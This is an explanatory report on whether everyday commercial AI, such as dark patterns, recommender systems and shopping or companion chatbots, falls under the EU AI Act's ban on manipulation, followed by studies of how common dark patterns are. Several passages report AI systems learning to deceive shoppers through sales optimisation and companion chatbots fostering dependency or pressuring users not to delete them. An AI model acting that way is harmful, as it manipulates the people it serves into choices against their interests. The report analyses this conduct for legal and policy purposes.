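# How Close Everyday Commercial AI Comes to the Manipulation Banned by the EU AI Act

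## The ban on manipulative AI and the practices compared with it

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Many face no new duties, some face strict ones, and Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices outright. The first item on that list, Article 5(1)(a), hereafter "the ban", prohibits marketing or using in the EU an AI system that employs subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

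The official texts on the ban discuss everyday software as well as more unusual technology. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles in the text published by the Council of the European Union, mentions images and sounds that people cannot perceive, virtual reality, and interfaces between brains and machines. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), the fullest official account of the ban, adds "dream-hacking" and games that read the player's brain activity, but it also contains examples about companionship apps and manipulative website design. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a review of the list of prohibited practices, states that the most harmful uses of AI for manipulative and addictive design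 already fall under Article 5.

The wording of the Act largely determines whether the manipulation it bans is rare or close to what people meet when they shop, scroll and chat. The ban has several conditions, and a practice breaches it only if it meets all of them.

### What Article 5(1)(a) requires

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. After amendments from the European Parliament, the final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques and harm to groups, and it applies even when nobody intended the system to distort behaviour. There would be little reason to compare the original proposal with online shops or social media feeds, because presumably few of them use subliminal techniques.

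In the final text, five things have to be true:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
4. It thereby leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

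The European Commission counts four conditions, because it treats the distortion and the changed decision as one. The substance is the same.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. A customer-service chatbot built on a language model meets this definition. A countdown clock that a web designer has set to restart every midnight infers nothing, so the ban does not cover it, however misleading it is. Pages that people design and software then adjusts are harder to classify. Both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its business, can breach the ban. If a software firm sells a sales chatbot to a furniture shop, the shop is responsible for how it uses the chatbot, while the Commission expects the firm to build in safeguards, exclude prohibited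 uses in its terms and tell the shop what human oversight the chatbot needs.

The European Commission gives text that flashes up during a video too briefly for the viewer to notice as an example of a subliminal technique. Its example of a manipulative technique is an advertising system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Its example of a deceptive technique is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. All three involve concealment, but the ban does not require it. According to recital 29, the ban also covers techniques that people notice but still cannot resist. This matters for shops and apps, where the pressure on customers is often visible.

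The European Commission reads "purposefully" more loosely than the word suggests. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because manipulation earned it better ratings from the people who scored its answers during training, and the ban can then apply even if nobody at the company planned it. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. It makes a similar exception for chatbots that invent facts, if the company warns users of the problem and keeps the system out of sensitive settings such as health or elections. Telling users that they are talking to a machine, which Article 50 of the Act separately requires, reduces the risk of deception but does not remove it. It is not yet clear whether judges will accept the Commission's reading of "purposefully".

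Material distortion means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would have. The distortion can be an aim or a by-product. It is the aim when a company builds hidden cues into a chatbot to push users into ruinous purchases. As an example of a by-product, the European Commission describes a well-being chatbot whose provider wants users to live more healthily, but which urges some of them to exercise without rest or drinking water.

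An authority does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. The Commission takes this approach from EU consumer law, under which a practice need only be likely to affect the choices of an average consumer, meaning someone reasonably well informed and observant. For the ban, the standard is the average member of the group that the system affects. Where a system tailors its pressure to one person, that average is of little use, and the Commission would let an authority examine the effect on the individual instead.

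The test for a changed decision is whether the person would have decided differently without the manipulation. Suppose a chatbot falsely describes a phone contract as the last one available at that price. The lie does not change the decision of a customer who had already settled on that contract, but it may change the decision of one who was still comparing offers. Because a likely change is enough, the authority would ask whether lies of this kind tend to change such choices. Decisions other than purchases also count, such as following the well-being chatbot's advice, and this is one way the ban is wider than consumer law.

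The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. It may affect the user or someone else, and it may build up over time. One of the European Commission's examples is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products and causes its customers large financial losses. In the Commission's view, a music service that infers listeners' moods and picks songs to match is outside the ban because it causes no significant harm, so long as it avoids playing them too many depressing songs. The legislators did not define "significant", so authorities must judge it case by case. Under recital 29, the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. However, a company is not responsible for harm that arises from circumstances outside the system that it could neither foresee nor control, such as a user's depression after events in their private life.

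There must also be a plausible causal chain from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum rightly treats this as a separate condition, because a system can be manipulative and its user harmed without one having led to the other.

A hypothetical case shows how easily a practice can fall outside the ban. An online shop trains a model to choose, for each visitor, the false stock warning most likely to hurry that person into paying. The shop uses an AI system, the technique is deceptive, and some visitors buy things they otherwise would not have. If the product is a €30 jumper, the ban probably does not apply, since each buyer loses little. If a lender uses the same technique to sell expensive loans to people who cannot repay them, the ban may well apply. But if the lender shows everyone the same false warning from a fixed template,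 the ban does not apply because no AI system is involved, even though the borrowers are just as badly off.

### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. As under Article 5(1)(a), material distortion of behaviour must be the aim or the effect, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely to. But the system need not use any subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Nor does the provision require that the person's ability to make an informed decision be appreciably impaired, which the European Commission explains by saying that vulnerable people have less capacity to make such decisions in the first place. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, an official German summary, mistakenly lists identical conditions for the two provisions,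 which makes Article 5(1)(b) seem harder to breach than it is.

One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that keeps children playing by rewarding them for riskier and riskier challenges, such as climbing furniture. Another is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in severe financial difficulty.

The protected groups include children, meaning people under 18, and people in a "specific social or economic situation". That phrase covers extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and the European Commission would extend it to temporary problems such as unemployment or heavy debt. The Commission would not extend it to the make of someone's phone or the size of their city, although sellers may well find such details useful. Loneliness does not count either, because anyone can be lonely. If a companion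 chatbot exploits the loneliness of an adult outside the protected groups, only Article 5(1)(a) can apply, and it also requires a manipulative technique.

When a system could fall under either provision, the Commission's test is which aspect of the system dominates. Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence if the technique would work on people regardless of any particular vulnerability, and Article 5(1)(b) does if the system singles out one of the listed groups.

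### Dates, fines and enforcers

Both provisions have applied since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission, the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, eighteen months after companies had to start complying. National governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities in charge, but the Commission reported in May 2026 that they were still doing so.

Providers and deployers that breach Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These are the highest fines in the Act. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million.

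The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 5(1)(a) and (b) unchanged. It added bans on AI that produces intimate images of real people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material, both of which apply from 2 December 2026. The change in who enforces the Act matters more for everyday commercial AI. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has sole charge, with some exceptions, of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. It therefore oversees a general chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model, and the feed of a very large social network. A small firm that runs a companion app on another company's model comes under a national authority, as does a shop that only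 uses another company's assistant on its website.

The AI Office can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, inspect a company's premises and order the company to give access to its systems. It can also close a case by making the company's promises binding. National authorities that suspect a breach by a company the AI Office supervises may ask the office to act, and it then has four months to say whether it will.

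The official material so far includes no court ruling on the ban, so its meaning depends heavily on the guidelines that the European Commission published on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, and the Commission calls its own examples indicative. The Commission also holds that authorities should read all the prohibitions in Article 5 narrowly, because violations of them interfere most with the freedoms of others and carry the highest fines. This is in some tension with its broad reading of "purposefully", so a company and its critics can each find support in the same document.

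### The everyday practices

A dark pattern is an interface design that uses pressure, deception or obstruction to get users to make choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a subscription service might let customers join with one click but make them telephone to cancel. The European Commission regards dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques under the ban when they are likely to cause significant harm. However, designers used dark patterns long before they had AI, and many dark patterns do not need it.

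A recommender system predicts how a user will respond to items and ranks them accordingly, as when a video app picks the next clip based on how long someone watched the previous ones. Companies often tune these systems to an engagement objective, a target such as clicks, replies or time spent. There is seldom doubt that a recommender system uses AI, but it is harder to tell whether its ranking is a manipulative technique. The Commission treats personalised recommendations as permitted persuasion, not manipulation, when they use transparent algorithms and let users set their preferences and controls.

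An AI shopping assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model that recommends or sells products in conversation. For example, a shopper types that she needs a waterproof jacket for less than €100, and the assistant suggests a few, explains why they suit her and offers to place the order. Unlike a ranked list, it can answer her doubts one by one, and she may not easily be able to tell whether the answers serve her interests or the seller's.

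Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, can fall inside or outside the ban under the European Commission's guidelines. As an example of the psychological harm that the ban addresses, the Commission describes an app that uses human-like emotional cues to make people dependent on it, to the point of addiction-like behaviour and a risk of suicide. It also describes an app that imitates human warmth and keeps users engaged in much the same way, so that a new user could hardly tell the two apart. The Commission considers this second app unlikely to cause significant harm, because it does not manipulate users in other ways or foster unhealthy attachment.

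One product can combine several of these practices. A companion app may use a dark pattern to make cancelling harder, and a shopping assistant may use a recommender system to choose which jackets to mention.

### Other laws on the same conduct

Older EU laws also restrict manipulation. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive selling to consumers anywhere in the EU, whether or not the seller uses AI. The Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. It also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including those from recommender systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes personal data to do so lawfully, fairly and transparently. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the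 EU's data protection authorities regard dark patterns as a breach of the fairness requirement.

These laws apply alongside the AI Act, and the same conduct can breach more than one of them. Unlike the ban, consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, as the European Commission notes, so the seller of the €30 jumper can break the UCPD without breaching the ban. A fine under the UCPD alone therefore does not show that the seller also breached Article 5.

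In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, whether or not they involve AI.

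## Three views of how far ordinary commerce is from the ban

Lawyers, officials and scholars disagree about how close the everyday practices of online shops, feeds and chatbots come to the manipulation banned by Article 5(1)(a). On the narrow reading, the ban covers only extreme cases and leaves normal selling alone. On the broad reading, its wording already covers a good deal of selling with AI, whatever the legislators intended. On the consumer-law view, manipulation is common but the ban misses nearly all of it, so consumer law has to address it. No court has settled the question, so the argument is mainly about the text of the Act and the Commission's guidelines, in which every side can find some support.

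### The ban reaches only extreme cases

The law firm Wiggin takes the narrow view. It reads the guidelines as saying that the legislation targets only exploitative practices likely to cause people serious harm, and that distinguishing manipulation from lawful persuasion is crucial. The examples it passes on are deceptive offers or scams aimed at older people, mental-health chatbots that exploit their users, and predatory financial products advertised in poor postcodes. None of these resembles an online shop sending its customers personalised discounts.

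Most of the support for this reading comes from the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a non-binding document from February 2025 that devotes several paragraphs to lawful persuasion. The guidelines start from recital 29 of the Act, under which common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not "in themselves" harmful manipulation. On this basis, the Commission does not regard using AI to match advertising to people's preferences as inherently manipulative, as long as the advertiser avoids subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques.

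The Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation mainly by openness. A persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but must explain what the system is for, give accurate information and leave people able to judge it for themselves. A manipulator usually works covertly and often exploits psychological weaknesses. The Commission also considers who benefits. If a company analyses its customers' emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, both sides gain, and the Commission calls this persuasion. An advertiser that secretly reads customers' emotions gains at their expense.

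Consent can make a suspect technique acceptable. In one of the Commission's examples, a language course uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster. The course is not manipulative if the learners know about the techniques and freely agree to their use.

Compliance with other laws also counts in a company's favour, so the ban will look remote to a business that already takes those laws seriously. A social network that personalises advertisements using data about what people do elsewhere online may need their free and informed consent under data protection law. If it obtains that consent properly, the Commission considers it more likely to be engaged in lawful persuasion. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise says that complying with the GDPR and the DSA can help a company show that it respects the ban.

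Ordinary commerce is further from the ban because a practice must meet all five conditions to be prohibited. The European Commission requires a substantial impact on behaviour and a substantially reduced ability to make informed decisions. Even a system that manipulates people stays outside the ban if it is not likely to do them significant harm. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and security training that fools employees with fake phishing messages. Suppose that half of all suspicious practices met each condition and that the conditions were independent. Only about 3% would then meet all five. In reality the conditions overlap, since a stronger technique is also more likely to do harm, so the true share would be higher, but still well below the share that meets any one condition.

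There is also a philosophical reason to keep the ban narrow. In *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025) define manipulation as an intentional algorithmic attempt to change someone's behaviour, and note that this covers a range from mild persuasion to coercion. If changing people's behaviour were wrong in itself, every election campaign would be unethical. They conclude that dark patterns are not always morally bad and recommend judging them case by case, in law as well as in ethics. A ban that carries fines of up to 7% of turnover needs a way to exclude harmless influence, and the harm threshold provides one.

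When the European Commission consulted national governments in May 2025, most of the member states at the meeting saw no need to amend the list of prohibited practices, and nine confirmed this in writing. This is only limited support for the narrow reading. The governments explained that the ban had applied for only a few months, that the enforcement system was not yet running and that they had little data. Their answers also don't show how much of ordinary commerce they think the list already covers, because a government that read the ban broadly would have had just as little reason to amend it.

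The exemption for persuasion is also limited, because Recital 29 protects only practices that are both common and legitimate. An online shop whose AI system invents stock warnings is neither open nor accurate, so it cannot call this lawful persuasion, even if many other shops do the same. To stay outside the ban, it would have to argue that the warnings change few decisions or do little harm. The narrow reading therefore depends more on the conditions about distortion and harm than on this exemption.

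### Ordinary commerce already comes close

The broad reading has fewer outright advocates, and the best arguments for it have to be pieced together from the guidelines. Lawyers who advise companies come close to it. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) warns businesses that advertising and other commercial uses of AI could in some cases be prohibited as manipulation or exploitation of vulnerabilities.

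Reuters' news report on the guidelines, *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, is blunter. It opens by stating that websites may not use AI to trick users into spending money. Its list of prohibited practices includes AI-enabled dark patterns designed to manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments". The Commission's chapter on manipulation doesn't use those words in any example. Its nearest example is a chatbot that uses advertisements to exploit users' emotional dependency or other weaknesses and push them into financial decisions that do them significant harm. The Reuters wording means much the same only if a substantial commitment is also significantly harmful.

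The central argument is that a company can fall under the ban without intending to manipulate anyone, because a distorting effect is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum lists this among its main conclusions about the ban, along with the high threshold that supporters of the narrow reading emphasize.

A shop might tell an AI system to raise sales, and the system might then try thousands of messages on visitors and keep the ones that sell. If a misleading message sells better than an honest one, the system keeps it, although nobody at the shop asked for deception. The European Commission accepts that a system may learn to deceive in this way, and that the objective of distorting behaviour may lie in the system rather than in the people who built or used it. Ordinary sales optimisation could therefore meet several of the ban's conditions without any bad intent. The shop's best defence would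 be that the manipulation was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions, but it would find this hard to argue if it had never checked its messages.

Much of modern marketing also matches the Commission's description of a manipulative technique. Such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence, and AI can adapt them to each person. In an example from Ruohonen and colleagues, a hotel-booking site exploits people's tendency to value what seems scarce by leading them to think that most rooms in a city are booked when plenty are available. If an AI model decides who sees that message and when, this common sales tactic becomes a deceptive technique deployed by an AI system.

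The researcher Théo Antunes would define persuasion even more narrowly. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*, a trade-press article on his doctoral work, he distinguishes five ways in which AI systems influence people. He treats only persuasion as positive, and defines it as convincing through logical reasoning. Very little advertising would fit that definition. But the Commission allows persuasion to appeal to emotions, so Antunes's categories are more useful for criticising advertising than for predicting what an authority would prohibit.

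Material distortion is also easier to establish than it sounds, because the test taken from consumer law requires only a likely effect. The European Commission cites two Court of Justice judgments that make the test even easier to meet. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court held that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. In *Compass Banca* (2024), it accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions, so a shop cannot defend itself simply by arguing that a sensible customer would have seen through the trick.

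The link with other laws reassures companies on the narrow reading, but it can also count against them. The Commission considers that systems which circumvent legal requirements to influence people are probably manipulating them. A shop that misleads customers in breach of the UCPD is therefore more likely to be judged manipulative than an advertiser that obeys the law.

Several of the Commission's examples show that the Act's prohibitions reach everyday businesses. In one, a game analyses how each child plays and gives unpredictable rewards to keep the child playing compulsively. Others involve insurance, such as using AI to target older people with policies they do not need or to charge people on low incomes more for the same cover. These examples are weaker evidence about Article 5(1)(a), because the Commission discusses them under Article 5(1)(b), which does not require a manipulative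 technique.

Harm is the hardest condition for the broad reading to meet. Its supporters can point out that the Commission tells authorities to consider how many people a practice affects, how long the harm lasts and how separate effects add up. A false stock warning that costs a million people €30 each costs them €30 million in total. But the Commission also insists that the effects on individuals be material and significant in each case, and on that wording the total would not be enough. The broad reading is therefore much more convincing for loans, investments and other costly commitments than for everyday purchases.

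### Manipulation is common, but the ban misses it

The consumer-law view agrees with the broad reading about how common manipulation is but disagrees about the remedy. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this view. The paper is about chatbots that offer a kind of therapy, but its main objection to the ban, that significant harm is very difficult to prove, matters for commerce too.

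Krook argues that people trust a chatbot more when it has a human name, face and manner, and that they are more likely to follow advice from something they trust. A chatbot may reinforce a user's low mood over weeks, months or years through exchanges that each seem insignificant. The ban covers harm that accumulates, but someone has to link the conversations to the harm, and Krook doubts that authorities could often do so.

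Krook's main example is a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Krook accepts that on one reading the ban would cover such a chatbot. An authority would still have to show that the chatbot purposefully manipulated the man, that the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and that the conversations caused his death even though he was already in despair. The company could reply that it wanted an engaged user and gained nothing from his death. Krook calls proving purposeful manipulation an exceptionally high bar. He adds that nobody brought a criminal or civil case, which may point to a lack of evidence.

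Krook does find some support for the idea that many small exposures can add up to a grave harm. The coroner at the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, found that she died from self-harm while suffering from depression and the effects of harmful online material. Platforms had selected some of that material for her without her asking. Krook treats the finding as a precedent. The comparison is useful, but a British coroner does not decide legal liability, and the finding does not bind EU authorities.

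Some of the obstacles Krook describes are smaller than he suggests. He relies partly on a 2023 draft of the Act, and he reads "purposefully" more strictly than the European Commission, which does not require any human to have intended the manipulation. An authority can also act before anyone is harmed, if significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission's example of a companionship app that makes users dependent, with a risk of suicide, resembles the Belgian case. But causation is still hard to prove, especially for people who were already unwell before using the app, the group in which Krook expects the most harm.

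He also expects little from the separate duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. In a study funded by Meta, users trusted an application more when it was labeled as using AI. People can also grow attached to a chatbot that they know is artificial.

The harm from a single dark pattern in an online shop is often easy to trace but too small to count as significant. Ruohonen and colleagues note that dark patterns have become extremely common in online marketplaces and can lead to wasted effort, emotional distress, and loss of money, privacy and control. Krook makes a similar point about social media. Someone who scrolls for longer than they meant to may only miss the chance to do the laundry, but the lost time may add up to years.

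The legislators could have chosen a lower threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum compares "significant harm" with "significant effect", the broader term in the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Profiling voters for political advertising, for example, could affect them significantly without doing them significant harm. A ban that used the GDPR's term would presumably cover far more of what advertisers do.

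Consumer law has no harm threshold. Krook applies the UCPD to two experiences that the scholar Claire Boine documented with Replika, a companion app. The chatbot sent her blurred sexual images and encouraged her to buy a subscription to see them. It also strongly discouraged her from deleting the app, insisting that she could not leave. Either episode would be hard to present as a significant harm, but Krook thinks both may breach the UCPD. Manipulating people into spending more time on a service than they would consciously choose may also breach it. Because the UCPD applies with or without AI, it covers a false countdown that a web designer wrote by hand.

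Krook also looks to data protection law and medical-device law. Data protection law restricts how long a company may keep the personal details that a chatbot needs to influence someone over months. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned Replika from processing personal data, mainly out of concern for children. Medical-device law is less useful because it depends on what the manufacturer says the product is for, and Replika's terms of service state that the company does not provide medical devices. Krook hopes these laws will together protect people, since none is enough alone.

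The consumer-law view is weaker here because the UCPD protects only commercial decisions. If a free chatbot persuades someone to exercise dangerously, there may be no purchase to challenge, and Article 5(1)(a) may be the better tool. The view is persuasive for selling, though. If it is right, shoppers would gain less from a broad reading of Article 5 than from stronger consumer rules, such as those expected from the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which is not yet law.

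### The Commission's answer in 2026

The Act requires the European Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year. In its first review, adopted on 20 May 2026, the Commission said it would recommend a change only if a new or emerging practice that the list does not cover undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU laws also leave a gap. These conditions make it unlikely that the ban will be extended to dark patterns, because consumer law and the DSA already restrict them. Supporters of the consumer-law view may find that sensible, but it makes it harder to argue for applying the AI Act's heavier fines to such practices.

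For the review, the Commission drew on a public consultation that ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and was mainly about other parts of the Act. It received 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 93 from associations, 56 from civil society organisations and 5 from consumer organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents, or about 60, proposed new prohibitions. The Commission reports that a significant number considered the existing list sufficient, but it counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied. The consultation is therefore a poor guide to how many people thought the ban was wide enough. It is also a poor guide to the views of consumer organisations, because so few took part.

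Several respondents asked how the Act classifies AI systems that enable dark patterns and addictive design. The Commission answered that existing prohibitions, in particular Article 5(1)(a) and (b), cover the most harmful instances. It added that the UCPD and the DSA may cover such practices whether or not they involve AI. It called these practices an important area of concern and committed to monitoring whether existing law still protects people well enough.

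This answer is partly consistent with each view. The Commission limits its claim to the most harmful instances, which is compatible with the narrow reading that most dark patterns fall outside the ban. But it also confirms that the ban covers some dark patterns and addictive designs, which are commercial techniques, and this is a large part of the broad reading. Its reference to the UCPD and the DSA fits the consumer-law view that those laws deal with the rest. The Commission did not name any product or practice that it considered harmful enough to fall under the ban, so the answer does little to clarify which ones do.

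One member state and several respondents were worried about chatbots that offer companionship or mental support. The Commission replied that the most harmful self-help chatbots potentially fall under Article 5, that other laws provide further safeguards, and that it would collect more evidence. It said Article 5 may also apply to AI-assisted scams and financial fraud if the financial harm is significant and there is a plausible causal link to the AI system, but it wants to see how member states interpret "significant" in practice.

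The Commission also reviewed 3,791 incidents recorded between January 2024 and May 2025 by a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It judged that almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. It examined around 30% in more detail, and about two thirds of those either fell within Article 5 or seemed serious enough to compare with it. That is roughly a fifth of the total, or some 750 incidents. The figure covers every practice on the prohibited list, including several uses of biometric data, so it doesn't measure manipulation alone. The monitor also collects mostly what the media report, and newspapers are much more likely to cover a deepfake scandal than a misleading button in a shopping app.

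The Commission did find one possible gap. AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent can do great harm, but the Commission concluded that Article 5(1)(a) does not cover them because they do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. The new bans of July 2026 deal with this problem. The wording of Article 5(1)(a) fits dark patterns better, because they work by changing what people decide, but it is unclear how much harm they do.

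The Commission acknowledged that its review was early. The enforcement rules did not yet apply, and the Commission found a lack of practical experience with the prohibitions. Its next assessment was due in 2026.

### What evidence can settle

Part of the disagreement is purely legal. A judge cannot determine from data how large a harm has to be before it is "significant", or whether small losses to many people can count together. But each view also relies on testable assumptions about what companies do and what happens to their customers.

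One assumption is about how common manipulative design is. If it is rare, the narrow reading is right in practice, however widely a court might interpret the text. Otherwise, supporters of that reading have to show that most manipulative design fails some other condition of the ban. Estimates depend heavily on definitions, because researchers who count every nagging pop-up as a dark pattern will find far more than those who look only for outright deception.

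The broad reading depends on AI systems choosing, writing or targeting the manipulation. If people design the tricks and software only displays them, the ban does not apply, but consumer law can still help. The most useful evidence would show what an AI system does when a company instructs it only to sell more or to hold attention.

The views also differ on how strongly these techniques change decisions. Article 5(1)(a) requires an appreciable impairment, so a design that annoys people without changing what they choose does not meet it. Experiments can compare the choices of people shown a manipulative design with those of people shown a neutral one. A large difference would support the broad reading, but it would not show that the manipulative design harmed anyone.

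The views differ most on the size of that harm. The narrow reading and the consumer-law view both rest on the assumption that ordinary commercial manipulation usually does little harm to each person. Evidence of large debts, lost savings or lasting psychological damage among ordinary users would count against both. If the losses are mostly a few euros or a wasted evening, the broad reading is wrong about most of what people encounter online, even if the manipulation is widespread, effective and done by AI.

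## How common dark patterns are and how strongly they work

Estimates of the share of websites and apps that use dark patterns range from about 11% to 97%. The audits looked at different services and counted different things, so both figures can be right. Fewer studies have tested experimentally how dark patterns affect people's choices, but their results agree more closely. Some common designs lead many people to accept offers they would otherwise have refused, though far fewer go on to pay.

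### Shops, apps and official sweeps

Mathur, Acar and colleagues made the first large count of dark patterns in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). They picked out the English-language shops from a list of about 361,000 popular websites and visited them with a program that acted like a customer. The program opened product pages, added goods to the basket, went on to the checkout where it could, and saved the text it found. It collected about 53,000 product pages from 11,286 shops.

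Software then sorted the text into about 10,000 groups of similar phrases, and the researchers searched these groups by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shops, or 11.1% of the sample. Most put pressure on the customer. Warnings of low stock appeared on 581 shops, countdown timers on 361, and messages about what other customers were buying or viewing on 264. Cruder tricks were much rarer. Seven shops slipped extra products into the basket, and five revealed new charges just before payment.

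The researchers call their total a lower bound. Their method depended on text, so it missed designs that rely on colour, size or position, such as a large green "accept" button beside a faint grey "decline". In a test on 100 product pages, their program reached the checkout on only 66, so the researchers probably also missed some charges that appear only at checkout.

A low-stock warning may be true. To find false messages, Mathur and colleagues had their program revisit the shops every four hours for five days. They checked, for instance, whether a timer ran out and then restarted with the same offer. They found 183 shops deceiving customers in this or a similar way, or 1.6% of the sample, out of the 11.1% that used some kind of dark pattern.

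Di Geronimo and colleagues found far more dark patterns in phone apps, with about 95% of the 240 apps in their 2020 audit containing them. But they defined dark patterns more broadly. According to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022), they used five types from earlier research by Gray and colleagues. One type is nagging, or repeating the same request, so an app that keeps asking for a rating would count. Mathur and colleagues had no such category.

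A 2022 behavioural study for the European Commission put the figure even higher, finding that about 97% of the most popular websites and apps in Europe use practices that users perceive as dark patterns (reported in Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*). But users may perceive a design as a dark pattern when it irritates them without misleading them. The Commission drew on the study for its October 2024 review of consumer law.

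Authorities run audits for a more practical reason, to decide where to act. EU consumer authorities checked 399 online shops in a 2023 sweep, and in 2024 consumer agencies and data protection authorities around the world examined websites by hand. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine people who work in or alongside regulators in the EU. These practitioners need solid evidence that a company broke a particular rule, and they can pursue only a few cases, so a long list of suspicious designs is of limited use to them. Some dark patterns closely match a rule. For example, the Court of Justice has ruled that companies may not tick a consent box in advance. A countdown timer is harder to act against, because the authority first has to show that the deadline is false.

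### Cookie banners

Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, examined cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking. Between January and October 2025, they visited 10,000 of the world's most popular websites, 2,000 from the EU and 2,000 with American ".us" addresses.

Their detector, UMBRA, first finds the banner by its code, wording and prominence on the page. It translates the text into English if necessary and sorts the buttons into those that accept, refuse or open further settings. It then records which cookies the site sets when the page loads and after the visitor accepts cookies, refuses them or closes the banner. It uses fixed rules to check for each of 19 dark patterns. One rule compares how many clicks it takes to accept and to refuse. Another checks for prices near words such as "reject", to detect sites that charge visitors who do not want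 tracking.

Ten of the 19 patterns come from earlier research. Singh and colleagues found no trace of five of them in any region:

- banners with an "accept" button and no alternative
- highlighted "accept" buttons
- refusal hidden behind a "more options" link
- close buttons that leave it unclear whether the visitor has consented
- sliders preset to allow tracking

They attribute the first pattern's disappearance to heavy fines but did not test that explanation. Other old patterns survive. In the EU, 79% of banners use difficult language and 49% cover most of the screen.

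The nine newer patterns are mostly less conspicuous. Several of them concern what happens after the visitor has made a choice.

| Newer dark pattern | EU (838 banners) | US (84 banners) |
|---|---|---|
| No plain explanation of what cookies are | 99% | 97% |
| Refusing takes more effort than accepting | 61% | 63% |
| First screen does not say what the data is for | 51% | 63% |
| Site sets cookies before the visitor chooses | 44% | 83% |
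| No way to withdraw consent | 42% | 54% |
| Withdrawal possible but difficult | 33% | 38% |
| Site sets cookies after the visitor refuses | 23% | 25% |
| No clear legal basis for using the data | 20% | 10% |
| Visitor must pay to refuse | 8% | 3% |

Singh and colleagues' 57% figure for difficult withdrawal in the EU is based only on the 480 banners where withdrawal was possible. Out of all 838 EU banners, the base they use elsewhere, the share is 33%.

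It is doubtful that the five older patterns have vanished. If refusing takes more effort than accepting on 61% of EU banners, it is surprising that none of them hides refusal behind a second screen. Singh and colleagues also link two suppliers of ready-made banners, Didomi and OneTrust, to highlighted "accept" buttons, although they count no such buttons. They tested the detector against 500 websites they had labelled by hand, but report its accuracy, between 92% and 99%, only for seven of the newer patterns. The evidence that new patterns are widespread is therefore stronger than the evidence that the old ones have gone.

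### Data brokers

*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) covers 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, from California's official register. State law entitles people to see what a broker holds about them, and the researchers looked for dark patterns in the process of requesting it. For 100 brokers, a person in California completed every step except the final submission, and two annotators reviewed the recordings. An AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 model audited the other 356 on its own.

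The most common dark pattern was "creating barriers", such as demanding a government identity document or making people install an app before they can send the request. The annotators found such barriers on 55.6% of their sites, and the agent found them on 48.6% of a different group of sites. The margins of error overlap, so the gap may be due to chance. However, the agent's rate was also lower for five of the other seven dark patterns, and it probably missed some cases.

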